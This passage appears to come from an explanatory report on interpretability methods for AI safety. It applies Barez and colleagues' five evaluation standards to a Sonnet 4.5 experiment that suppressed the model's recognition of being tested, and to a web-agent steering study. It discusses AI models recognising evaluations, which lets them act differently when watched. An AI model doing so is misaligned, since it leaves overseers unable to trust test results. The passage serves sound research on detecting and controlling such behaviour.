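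Barez and colleagues suggest how to judge such evidence without settling the disagreement. They recommend that researchers define the model and behaviour in advance, compare their method with simple baselines such as random directions, repeat it with different random seeds and settings, and report both failures and successes. They propose measuring five things: whether estimates of importance match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the result is, whether the proposed mechanism has the claimed causal effect, and whether people can understand the explanation.

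By these standards, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment's strongest evidence is for a causal effect, which the random controls support. The evidence for stability is mixed, because the effect varied between sets of scenarios and between versions of the model. Coverage is the largest gap, because nobody measured how much of the model's ability to recognize tests remained after suppression. The web-agent study has similar strengths and weaknesses. Steering had a strong causal effect, but the effect was unstable when the format changed, and the study left most of the mechanism unexplained.

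Barez and colleagues warn that using interpretability for safety risks creating false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, and that guarantees built on such understanding may fail unexpectedly. Their own standards can't fully prevent this. They acknowledge that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, that measuring all five properties may take too many resources in large studies, and that a method can do well on recalling facts but poorly on reasoning. A developer who cites an ablation in a safety case therefore still has to justify how much unexplained behaviour is acceptable for the intended use.
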